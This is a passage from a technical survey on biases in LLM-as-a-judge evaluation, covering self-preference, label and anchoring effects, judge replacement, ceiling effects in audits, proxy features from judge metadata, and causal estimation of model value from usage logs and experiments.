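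Zhang and colleagues conclude that averaging over the three judges largely removes the bias, because the average order matches the order from ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, another word-overlap metric. This is weak evidence, because ROUGE matched the experts poorly on coherence in SummEval. A more direct check is to compare the average with the one judge that wrote neither text in each pair. On reviews, Gemini put Claude ahead of GPT-5 by 4.0 to 3.8, while the average put GPT-5 ahead by 0.03. The neutral judge agreed with the average on the other five pairs. Averaging may therefore have left one of the six pairs in the wrong order, though the gaps are too small to be sure. The average also depends on which judges are included, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that someone could deliberately choose a panel that favours one model family.

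A judge that is generous to its own family may also be generous to everyone. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) separates favouritism from general leniency using papers that had received both a human peer review and one written with a language model's help. The assisted reviews gave ratings 0.340 higher than the human reviews on papers written with such help, and 0.244 higher on papers written without it. Most of the 0.340 gap was therefore general leniency, which doesn't affect a ranking. The remaining 0.096 is weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058).

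It is less clear why judges prefer their own texts. A judge might recognise and reward its own work, or it might like the style it also writes in. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison by having ten models select sets of story constraints from a shared pool, then judge one another's selections. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and strictness. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

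A belief about authorship is enough to bias a judge. But hiding model names doesn't make an ordinary evaluation blind, because a written summary, unlike a list of constraints, has a style. If the judge favors that style, the model keeps its advantage even without a label.

### Overlap with human summaries

Fang and colleagues asked whether judges prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, and whether the preference depends on how similar the two are. To control for length, they used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100 words. Nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters made more than 94,000 judgements about 6,744 machine summaries. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The researchers measured similarity by averaging two ROUGE scores and two BLEU scores.

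The judges rarely chose the human summary. For every judge except the smallest, Gemma-3-1B, the preference for the machine summary was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. This pattern held even for summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the judges were not just preferring their own output. In a ranking, this bias would favour models whose wording is furthest from the human reference, which is the opposite of ROUGE's bias.

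This may not be a bias, however. Judges have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical summaries, so consistent verdicts of any kind should become rarer as overlap rises. The summaries with the highest overlap also came from a different procedure, in which models rephrased the human summary while keeping its long phrases. And the machine summaries may have been better. Many were more coherent than the human ones in SummEval, which took its articles from CNN/DailyMail, the source of about half of Fang and colleagues' articles. Fang and colleagues had no independent quality ratings to settle this, and they didn't rank models. Liu and colleagues, with much stronger judges and different sources, found that human summaries won most comparisons, so the preference for machine text is not universal.

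### Labels and earlier scores in the prompt

Judge prompts often include metadata about an output, such as the model's name, the attempt number or an earlier score. This is different from judge metadata, which an evaluator records after the judgment. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of judge biases, listed a tendency to judge differently when the prompt gives well-known model names instead of anonymous aliases.

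Tapwal and colleagues changed the labels on fixed texts. For each document, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary. Two human annotators checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The prompt labelled one summary as written by a language model ("LLM") and the other as written by a traditional summarisation program, or the reverse. Another version had official-looking badges that contained no information. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 out of 1,000 comparisons.

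| Judge | No labels | "LLM" on summary 1 | "LLM" on summary 2 | Empty badges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The shifts are too large to be noise. Tapwal and colleagues think the judges were following the labels, but no judge switched to summary 2 when the "LLM" label moved there, as a judge that favoured the label should have. The counts support only the weaker claim that adding any label shifted the verdicts, mostly in favour of summary 1. The reason is unclear, since the researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries.

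If an evaluation shows a model's name beside every one of its outputs, this kind of disturbance could become a permanent bonus or penalty for that model. The experiment shows that a small change can decide a close comparison, but it doesn't demonstrate a ranking reversal, because neither summary was really better. When the summaries differed greatly in quality, with one written by a language model and the other produced by an older extractive program, the same judges chose the language model's summary at least 970 times in 1,000.

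It is more tempting to leave an earlier score in a prompt, because many systems send weak drafts back for revision and then judge them again. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of doing so on 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored the texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random from 0 to just under 4, the threshold for accepting a text. The third mentioned only a revision. The researchers called each judge 100 times per text in each condition, at each of four temperature settings (which control how random a model's replies are). Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271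 gave a usable score.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
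| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

When the prompt included an earlier score and an attempt number, scores fell for all eight judges, and for seven of them the interval for the fall excludes zero. The average fall was 0.322 on summarisation and 0.047 on code review. The earlier score may not explain the whole fall, since the attempt number was added at the same time. The exact value of the earlier score mattered in some cases and not in others. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the first digit of its score was almost always a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the metadata didn't help on that summary, where its score fell by 0.457 with the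 warning and 0.429 without it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured scores but did not rank models. Much of the shift in scores should cancel if every model's outputs come with similar metadata, but it won't if one system revises its drafts and keeps the old scores in the metadata while another answers once. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the revising system could lose about 0.4 points, far more than the gaps between the closest models in SummEval.

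When a judge sees an earlier verdict, it also corrects fewer mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 messages that another classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6 per cent of them when it saw only the message, and 11.3 per cent when the prompt included the wrong label. It was not unreasonable for the judges in the main experiment to use the random scores, since these looked like real evaluations and a real earlier score usually contains information. But an evaluator who treats a score that partly copies an earlier one as an independent measurement will be too confident.

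### Replacing the judge

When one judge scores every model, its general strictness cancels. Leaderboards sometimes keep old results while a newer judge scores the newcomers. If judge 1 scored model A and judge 2 scored model B, the comparison becomes

J₂(B) − J₁(A) = [V(B) − V(A)] + [b₂(B) − b₁(A)]

and any difference in strictness between the judges counts for or against B. This can be large. The twelve judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000 when they scored the same essays. On another set of essays, the spread was 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, compared with about 1 per cent between two trained humans. Yet the judges' correlations with the reference scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone who checked a new judge only by correlation would miss the problem entirely.

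Rescoring all the models with the new judge removes the difference in strictness, but the new judge still has its own preferences among models. Changing the judge changed the winner in *MemoryCD*, and in Han and Kim's Arena data it changed how closely the ranking matched the users' ranking. Neither result shows that newer judges are worse. If each upgrade brought the judge closer to human verdicts, the rankings might converge.

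Yang, Hou and Yang tested this on four datasets of judgements, using Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 0.463 to 0.617. Of the 18 steps between neighbouring models that they tested, only this one and the same step on Chatbot Arena data remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No MiniMax release differed from the next by more than 0.022 on the pairwise datasets. On PandaLM, a broad set of answer pairs, the largest Qwen3 judge scored 0.769 and the smallest 0.779. No single judge was best on all the datasets.

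Two judges could each be right 85 per cent of the time and still rank models differently, because their mistakes could favour different models. The study compared judges with reference verdicts and did not rank candidate models, so it doesn't show whether the MiniMax releases would have produced the same leaderboard. Staying with one company's judges doesn't guarantee consistent results either. *Reliability without Validity* reports a Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.653 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

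### Audits that find the wrong bias

The studies above can also mismeasure bias. The difference-in-differences calculation is especially prone to error when a rating scale has a top score. Suppose judge P gives every summary by model A a 4.7 and every summary by model B a 3.9. Judge Q favours neither model but is 0.5 points more lenient. It would give A 5.2 and B 4.4, but the scale ends at 5, so it records 5.0 and 4.4. A's lead is 0.8 under P and 0.6 under Q. If Q comes from the same company as B, an auditor who subtracts the two leads will report an own-family preference of 0.2 that doesn't exist.

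The ceiling can also hide a real preference. If Q came from A's company and added a further 0.3 to A's scores, the recorded scores would stay the same, and the audit would still show a preference for B. Scores in *MemoryCD* averaged between 3.8 and 6.1 on a ten-point scale, so a ceiling is an unlikely explanation there. It is a more serious concern when strong models receive mostly fours and fives on a five-point scale.

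In *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, Yamauchi (2020) raises a more general objection while studying attitudes to gun control. Survey answers and ratings put things in order but don't measure how far apart they are. If a lenient judge turns a 4 into a 5 for one model and a 2 into a 3 for another, the scale doesn't show whether the two steps are equally large. Stretching the top of the scale would make the judge look biased towards the first model, and compressing it would have the opposite effect. To rule this out, an auditor has to compare whole score distributions, because the result of comparing averages can change when the scale is stretched or compressed.

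Kapetanovic and colleagues checked whether a ceiling could explain their result, since a text that already scores close to 5 has little room to rise and almost any disturbance will show up as a fall. Before adjustment for judge and type of task, the falls were larger for texts near the top. The researchers then looked only at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose normal score was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The average change across these 60 was still −0.227 (interval −0.343 to −0.098), and scores fell in 50 of them, so the ceiling may have added to the effect but did not create it.

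Software can also make judges appear biased when they are not. Yang, Hou and Yang ran an experiment in which pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and their program recorded an "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first reply. They had not stored the replies, so they could not tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate came from this rule. In an audit of position bias, the same rule would make judges appear to prefer the first answer, and it would affect weak judges most. In the anchoring study, unusable replies left 27.4 per cent of the planned three-way comparisons incomplete for Llama-3.2-3B and none for GPT-4.1.

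## How proxy features from judge metadata shift a model's estimated value

A judge's reply usually contains more than a score, such as sub-scores, a written rationale and a list of doubtful claims. The evaluation program may save these as judge metadata, along with its own notes about ties and unreadable replies. Evaluators already have these records when the run ends, so they may use some of them as proxy features, which stand in for the reward or target quality, or help predict them. A proxy feature can track the reward closely across outputs and still put two models in the wrong order.

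### Records and their uses

The table lists common kinds of judge metadata and a way in which each could differ between two equally good models.

| Record | Example for one summary | Possible difference between equally good models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-scores | Coverage 4, faithfulness 5 | Equal totals can come from opposite strengths |
| Confidence | The judge reports being 90 per cent sure | An unusual style may make the judge less sure |
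| Flagged claims | Two statements marked as unsupported | Longer summaries contain more statements to flag |
| Rationale | Sixty words of explanation | The judge may write more about longer summaries |
| Ties | No winner between two summaries | Summaries worded like the baseline's may tie more often |
| Failed parses | A reply without a readable score | Long or oddly formatted outputs may cause more failures |
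| Judge version | The judge's name and release date | A newer version may have scored only the newest models |

The judge's records can overlap. In Jin and Syrgkanis's study, the judge gave each summary sub-scores from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and counted its unsupported claims. A summary could get a 5 for faithfulness only if it had no unsupported claims, so the count and the faithfulness score measure much the same thing.

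The simplest use of a record is to replace the reward. An evaluator might rank models by flagged claims per summary, because a count seems more objective than a score. The evaluator can also use metadata to predict the reward. They obtain the reward for a few hundred outputs, perhaps from experts or an expensive judge, fit a regression that predicts it from the metadata, and apply the regression to thousands of outputs that have only metadata. This is appealing when labels are scarce, because a regression on a few proxy features needs far fewer labels than one on the full text. Jin and Syrgkanis say such features help when they retain what the reward depends on and hurt when they leave it out. Their tests on summaries and code patches included cases of both.

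An evaluator can also use metadata to decide which judgements to trust and which to drop, reweight or recheck. This can change a model's estimated value even though the metadata never enter the reward. Suppose a model averages 0.8 on 80 easy articles and 0.4 on 20 hard ones, so its overall mean is 0.72. If the judge's replies for the hard articles are unreadable and the evaluator drops those judgements, the model's mean rises to 0.8. A competitor whose judgements were all readable gets no such increase.

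### The error for each model

Let R be the reward of an output, P its proxy features, and g the function that turns the features into a predicted reward. J(k) is the average of R over the outputs of model k, as before, and G(k) is the average of g(P) over the same outputs. The predictor therefore misvalues model k by

δ(k) = J(k) − G(k) = mean of [R − g(P)] over the outputs of model k

A positive δ(k) means that the predictor undervalues the model. If A has the higher reward, the predictor puts B first exactly when

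δ(A) − δ(B) > J(A) − J(B)

This has the same form as the condition for a reversal caused by judge bias. When R comes from a judge, the two errors combine. Since J(k) = V(k) + b(k), the gap between the predicted value and the true one is

G(k) − V(k) = b(k) − δ(k)

The errors may happen to cancel for some models, but an evaluator has no reason to expect this.

It might seem that a regression takes care of δ(k), because its errors average out. An ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept does have errors that average exactly zero over the labelled outputs it was fitted to. But when those outputs come from several models, the zero applies to all of them together:

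Σ π(k) δ(k) = 0

where π(k) is model k's share of the labelled outputs and δ(k) is its average error on them. If the regression undervalues one model, it must overvalue at least one other. With two models and equal shares, the errors are equal and opposite, so the gap between the models is wrong by twice as much as either value. A separate intercept for each model would bring every δ(k) to zero on the labelled outputs, but it requires labelled outputs from every model.

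### A proxy that leaves out faithfulness

Suppose the reward is the mean of faithfulness and coverage, and the proxy keeps only coverage. Model A averages 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 for coverage, and model B averages 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.75 and 0.70, so A leads by 0.05.

Suppose also that faithfulness doesn't vary with coverage among summaries by the same model. An extra 0.1 of coverage then adds 0.05 to the reward, which is a slope of 0.5. An evaluator who has labels only for A's summaries would find this slope and fit the predictor

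g(coverage) = 0.45 + 0.5 × coverage

It gives A the correct value of 0.75 but gives B 0.85, which puts B ahead by 0.10. In the notation above, δ(A) is 0 and δ(B) is −0.15. The difference of 0.15 is three times A's true lead. It equals half the gap in faithfulness, which is the part of the reward that the proxy omits.

Using labels from both models lowers the slope, because the model with higher average coverage has the lower average reward. The size of the drop depends on how much coverage varies among the summaries of a single model. The table shows the result for equal numbers of labelled summaries from A and B.

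| Standard deviation of coverage within each model | Fitted slope | Predicted value of A | Predicted value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.690 | 0.760 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.735 | 0.715 |

The order in the last row is correct, but only because the slope is negative. The predictor now gives a summary a lower reward the more of the article it covers, so using it to choose among four drafts by the same model would tend to select the worst. With many models, the averages rarely fall on one line, so even a correct order would be luck.

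A stronger correlation between proxy and reward doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Suppose A's faithfulness is always 0.3 above its coverage and B's is always 0.2 below its coverage. The averages are the same as before, but coverage now predicts the reward perfectly within each model's summaries, with a slope of 1. A predictor with that slope puts B ahead by 0.20, twice its earlier lead. Testing the predictor on new summaries from only one model would not reveal the error.

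Comparing the models on labelled outputs alone avoids the proxy, but the result can be noisy. With 20 labels per model and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is 0.063, so A would rank first about 79 per cent of the time. The predictor with slope 0.5, applied to thousands of summaries, would instead rank B first almost every time. If δ(A) − δ(B) were only 0.01, however, the predictor would be the better choice, because A would keep most of its lead and there would be almost no sampling noise.

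### When a proxy is safe

A proxy introduces no bias if, among outputs with the same proxy features P, the expected reward E[R | P, k] is the same for every model k. If g equals that shared expected reward, δ(k) is zero for every model. The coverage example violates the condition. With a slope of 0.5 within each model, summaries with coverage of 0.7 have an average reward of 0.80 if A wrote them and 0.65 if B did. Plotting reward against coverage separately for each model would show two parallel lines instead of one.

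The predictor must also have the right functional form. Suppose the reward is the square of coverage for every summary, so the condition holds exactly. A's summaries all have coverage of 0.5, while half of B's have 0 and half have 1. The true values are 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B, but a straight line fitted to equal numbers of summaries from each model predicts an average of 0.375 for both.

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because the outcomes they care about can take years to appear. A trial might measure blood pressure as a surrogate outcome instead of waiting to count strokes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats a judge's score as a surrogate for a measure of quality that is harder to obtain, and connects this to a literature on surrogate endpoints that includes Prentice (1989). It also borrows the surrogate index from Athey and colleagues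 (2019), which predicts the harder-to-obtain outcome from measurements that are easier to obtain. Unlike lower blood pressure, which may itself prevent strokes, a higher judge score doesn't make a summary better, so Landesberg and Narayan describe the score and the quality label as parallel measurements of the same response.

Under mean sufficiency, once the judge score of a response is known, the prompt and text don't change its expected quality. This is a strong condition, and estimated values can be unbiased without it. It is enough for the prediction errors to average zero for each model, even if the predictions are too high for some outputs and too low for others. A correct ranking requires even less, since an average error that is the same for all models leaves their order unchanged.

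Similar models are more likely to meet these conditions. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a predictor to one system's responses, using GPT-5's scores as the reference for quality. The predictor also worked for three related systems, but it overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on average.

When the conditions fail badly enough, the result is the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that correlates positively with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. Landesberg and Narayan, citing VanderWeele (2013), note that this can happen even when the correlation is high. In the coverage example, switching from A to B raises coverage, and higher coverage goes with higher reward among each model's summaries, but the switch lowers the average reward from 0.75 to 0.70.

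### Metadata that only predict the judge

A proxy can also predict the reward almost perfectly because both come from the same judge. If a judge gives a summary low marks for faithfulness after flagging six claims, the flag count will predict the faithfulness score well. The judge can be this consistent even if the claims it flagged were correct.

One of Jin and Syrgkanis's rewards was a weighted average of the four sub-scores. A linear regression on the same sub-scores predicted this reward with an R² of 1.000 on articles outside the training set, explaining all the variance. When they replaced the weighted average with a steep curve and a penalty for unsupported claims, the R² fell to 0.779, although the summaries and sub-scores were unchanged. The R² values measure how close each reward is to a linear formula in the sub-scores, not whether the judge read the articles correctly. This is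 not a mistake in the study, which defines the judged reward as its target, but it would be a mistake to cite the 1.000 as evidence that the sub-scores measure quality.

In the earlier equation, a good fit brings δ(k) close to zero but leaves b(k) unchanged. If the judge ranks the worse model first, a perfect predictor of the judge's reward will do the same. A test on new outputs would still confirm the predictor's accuracy, because the same judge would score them.

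The judge's confidence is a less obvious proxy feature. Suppose a judge gives summaries higher scores and more confident verdicts when their tone is assertive. An evaluator who notices that confidence predicts the score might take this as a sign that the judge scores quality accurately, or might give confident verdicts extra weight, which would strengthen the bias toward an assertive tone.

Testing whether metadata predict quality requires ratings from a source other than the judge. A second judge only partly solves this, because two judges may share a bias. Even when predictions correlate highly with expert ratings over all outputs, the average error can differ between models and distort the ranking, so the evaluator has to compare predictions with ratings separately for each model.

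### Predicting when a judge is reliable

Features can also predict how far to trust a judge on a particular output. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that uses such predictions to choose a panel of judges for each output. Its features come from the texts and include word counts, the ratio of summary length to article length, readability measures, and numbers derived from embeddings, which represent a text's topic and style. The system does not use judge metadata, such as confidence, but this could be added.

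The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of ten judges on each criterion, using outputs that had reference ratings, mostly from humans. Each classifier estimates the probability that the judge's score will fall within a set distance of the reference rating once both are rescaled to 0–1. For a new summary, the system selects the judges with the highest probabilities and averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities. If two judges with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 gave scores of 4 and 2, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4 and the final score 3.2. The researchers chose the panel size, between two and nine judges, using separate validation data.

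They compared the system with each judge alone and with four static juries, which use fixed judges and weights for every output. The table shows Kendall's tau between the scores and the reference ratings of summaries, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Criterion | Jury-on-Demand | Static juries | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 0.48 | 0.44–0.47 | 0.46 |
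| Groundedness | 0.54 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.56 |
| Relevance | 0.64 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues write that their system had the highest average correlation in every category, but it scored lower than all four static juries on groundedness (whether the article supports the summary). Its lead over the best static jury on completeness was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). So for summaries, choosing judges case by case brought little or no gain over a good fixed panel.

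The gains were larger for answers based on retrieved documents, especially on completeness, where the system reached 0.50 and the best static jury 0.38. But the researchers created those completeness ratings themselves by deleting sentences from reference answers and assigning lower scores to the shortened versions, so length partly predicts the rating. They did the same with the SummEval articles, where the system scored 0.72 and the static juries 0.60 to 0.69. On summaries of Reddit posts that people had rated for coverage, the system scored 0.38, below every static jury (0.40 to 0.44), though it led on UniSumEval, a third dataset, by 0.66 to 0.63.

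This could explain some of the gain, because a predictor of reliability can end up predicting the score. A harsh judge will be close to the human rating whenever that rating is low. If short summaries usually get low ratings, the system will learn to choose harsh judges for them, and being short will lower a summary's score even though no one made length part of the reward. Li and colleagues describe something similar for groundedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the top score too often, and the system chose it least often for long answers, which more often deserved the middle score. That choice was correct in that dataset, but in a ranking of models it could hurt a model whose texts are better than their length suggests.

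Differences in strictness also no longer cancel when the judge changes between outputs. Suppose judge P scores everything 0.1 lower than judge Q, and the system uses P for long summaries and Q for short ones. A model that writes long summaries then loses 0.1 relative to one that writes short ones. The training labels allow this bias because a judge counts as reliable whenever its score is within the permitted distance of the human rating. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may consistently score too high or too low, and report that recalibrating the scores sometimes made the problem worse. They tested agreement on single outputs and did not rank models.

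The reliability estimates could still be useful without changing any scores. They were higher for cases the jury judged correctly than for those it got wrong, so an evaluator could send outputs with low estimates to human readers. However, the estimates carried over only partly to subjects left out of training, possibly because the classifiers had learned which dataset a text came from. The embedding features clearly separated Reddit posts from the other sources. The classifiers may therefore need retraining for new kinds of text.

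### Finding features in rationales

A judge's rationale can mention features of a response that are missing from the rubric. The simplest way to use the rationale is to count words such as "unsupported" or "detailed", but the counts also depend on which words the judge tends to use. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) develops a method intended to separate the features of the response from the judge's word choice.

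A language model first compares items in pairs and writes down how they differ and which item is stronger in each respect. A second call groups these remarks into a shared list of features, so that "clearer" and "easier to follow" might become one feature. For every pair and feature, the data then show that the judge favoured the first item, favoured the second or didn't mention the feature. The researchers fit a statistical model in which each item has a hidden score on each feature. If Δ is the first item's score minus the second's, then

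probability that the judge mentions the feature = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

probability that it favours the first item, if it mentions the feature = σ(Δ + β)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The first probability rises with the size of the difference in either direction, so a judge's silence is evidence that two items are similar. The constant γ captures how readily the judge mentions the feature, and β captures its preference for the first position. Suppose one item is stronger by 1 and β is 0.3. The judge will favour it 79 per cent of the time when it comes first and 67 per cent when it comes second. The model attributes that difference to position and leaves the item's score unchanged.

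Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with known differences in experience, education and other qualities. It recovered all the planted features it was meant to find, while language models that read the whole set at once missed some and blended others together. On Reddit debates, its features predicted which arguments were persuasive about as well as established methods did. They also prove that, for a single feature and with every pair compared, the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of items grows, but in practice they compare far fewer pairs. They did not test the method on summaries or use it to rank language models.

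The method corrects for position and for the judge's tendency to mention some features more than others, but not for the judge's errors about the items themselves. If a judge regularly mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, confident summaries will get high accuracy scores. Rationales can also be wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, a summary of a Reddit post about a girlfriend's lie only repeated the opening lines, which gave the couple's ages and how long they had been together. Gemma-3-27B wrote that the summary captured all the key events, including the lie, apparently because it had confused the post with the summary. A feature score based on that rationale would rate the summary's coverage as excellent.

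For this reason, rationales are better suited to auditing a judge than to estimating quality. Arnaudo and colleagues show how to split a judge's overall preference into the features that account for it. If an evaluator found that model B's lead came almost entirely from "more detail", readers could decide whether they wanted the detail.

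## Proxy features tested on summaries and code patches

Jin and Syrgkanis tested proxy features on real summaries and code patches. They estimated model values from ratings in a large usage log, which may be biased, and a small unbiased experiment. One of the six methods they compared uses the log only to learn proxy features, then predicts the reward from those features alone. On summaries, this method was the worst of the six at choosing a model for each article, but the best of the four methods compared at estimating each model's average reward.

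### Why usage logs mislead

A usage log records which model each user chose, what the model wrote and how the user rated it. Suppose half of a service's users are specialists, who rate strictly, and the other half are general readers. Both groups rate model A 0.10 higher than model B, but most specialists choose A and most general readers choose B.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating by specialists | 0.60 | 0.50 |
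| Average rating by general readers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specialists' share of the model's users | 80% | 20% |
| Average rating in the log | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average if all users rated both models | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In the log, B scores 0.08 higher than A, although everyone prefers A. A's score is 0.09 too low and B's is 0.09 too high, and the combined error of 0.18 is larger than A's true lead. This is confounding, because the kind of user affects both which model is chosen and how it is rated. As with judge bias, a longer log would not correct the order.

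If the log recorded each user's profession, an evaluator could compare the models within each group. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) discusses the harder case of a hidden confounder, which the data don't record. In its example, patients who take good care of their health are also more likely to seek treatment, so treated patients would have been healthier even without treatment. No one can prove from such data alone that there is no hidden confounder.

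Ordinary benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same prompts and the same judge, but an evaluator who wants to know what real users think may have little more than a log.

### What an experiment and a replay can identify

Jin and Syrgkanis use two sources of data in addition to the log. A small experiment assigns models to users at random and collects the users' ratings. A replay sends stored prompts to every model and saves the outputs without ratings.

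Suppose that every summary in the example is either good or weak, and that model A writes good summaries 75 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. Specialists give good summaries 0.7 and weak ones 0.3, while general readers give them 1.0 and 0.6, which produces the averages in the table. In the experiment both models get the same mix of users, so good summaries average 0.85 and weak ones 0.45 whichever model wrote them. The replay shows how often each model writes a good summary. Combining the two gives A a value of 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.75 and B a value of 0.65.

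In general, let r*(x, m) be the average rating that text m would get from the users who send prompt x. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that

q(x, a) = mean of r*(x, m) over the texts m that model a writes for x

V(a) = mean of q(x, a) over the prompts

where q(x, a) is the value of model a on one prompt. The experiment identifies r* and the replay identifies the distribution of texts. The theorem needs five assumptions, listed here with an example of how each could fail.

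| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Among users with the same prompt, the experiment assigns models independently of hidden traits | Some users switch back to their favourite model |
| The replay produces the texts that users would have received | The provider has since updated the model |
| A rating depends only on the prompt, the text and the user | Users see the model's name and react to it |
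| Given the prompt and the model, hidden traits don't affect the text | The model remembers a user's earlier conversations |
| The experiment covers the same mix of prompts as the intended use | Only the company's staff took part |

Random assignment makes users' hidden traits unrelated to the model they get. By the fourth assumption, the text gives no further information about those traits once the prompt and model are known. Among users with the same prompt, the traits are therefore unrelated to the model and text taken together. The people who rate any given text in the experiment are then a representative sample of the users with that prompt, so their average rating is r*(x, m). Since the model affects the rating only through the text, an evaluator can apply r* to the texts from the replay and take the average. The first step of this proof fails in the log because A's texts go mainly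 to specialists.

This proof does not use the log, so the comparison is valid without it, though the log can reduce noise later. The theorem also covers only the kinds of text that appear in the experiment. If a new model writes in a style that no participant has rated, the replay will produce its texts, but we cannot identify their ratings.

In theory, the log could sometimes be enough without an experiment, using front-door adjustment, a statistical method Judea Pearl introduced in 1995. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives three conditions for the method: the model affects the rating only through the text, no hidden factor influences both the choice of model and the text, and no hidden factor influences both the text and the rating once the model is known. Jin and Syrgkanis's assumptions appear to satisfy all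 three among users with the same prompt.

The calculation works in the example. Good summaries average 0.76 in the log when A wrote them and 0.94 when B did, because different users read each model's summaries. Half of all users chose each model, so the two numbers get equal weight and average 0.85, as in the experiment. For weak summaries, 0.36 and 0.54 average to 0.45.

But this requires every kind of text to come from both models. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) calls this a common-support condition and adds that researchers have rarely applied the front-door method. Two models almost never write the same summary word for word, so an evaluator can't learn from the log how B's users would have rated A's exact text. The evaluator could group texts by features found in both models' texts, as the example does with "good" and "weak". The features would then have to capture everything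 in the text that affects the rating, which is a strong assumption about proxies. With random assignment, identification doesn't require that assumption.

### Six ways to use a few ratings

The theorem requires r* for every text, but an experiment with 200 ratings covers very few texts. The evaluator has to predict r* for the rest from features of the prompt and text. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods, all based on ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients.

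| Method | Name in the paper | How it predicts the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment-only | EXP-Only | Regression on text features, fitted to the experiment |
| Log-only | OBS-Only | Regression on text features, fitted to the log |
| Proxy | Representation-EXP | Regression on proxy features, fitted to the experiment |
| Grounded | Grounded | Log-only prediction minus a correction learned from the experiment |
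| CVCI | CVCI | One regression on text features, fitted to both sources |
| CVCI-Residual | CVCI-Residual | Log-only prediction plus a correction on proxy features, fitted to both sources |

The proxy method takes features from the log but ignores the users' ratings there. It uses auxiliary data, such as metadata about each output, to learn a small set of numbers describing a prompt and its output. It then uses ratings from the experiment to fit the reward as a function of these numbers. Fitting only a few coefficients should require few ratings, and the method is meant to keep biased ratings out of the fit. If the features leave out something that affects the reward, the prediction can misvalue models in the way derived earlier.

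The log-only method predicts ratings from the text, which makes it less naive than ranking models by their average rating in the log. In the example, good summaries average 0.832 over the whole log and weak ones 0.480. Applying these averages to each model's mix of good and weak summaries gives 0.744 for A and 0.656 for B, which is the correct order and almost the correct gap. The bias returns if the features identify which model wrote a text. If they identified A's style perfectly, a regression could predict low ratings for texts in that style, and the estimates would return to the misleading 0.66 for A and 0.74 for B.

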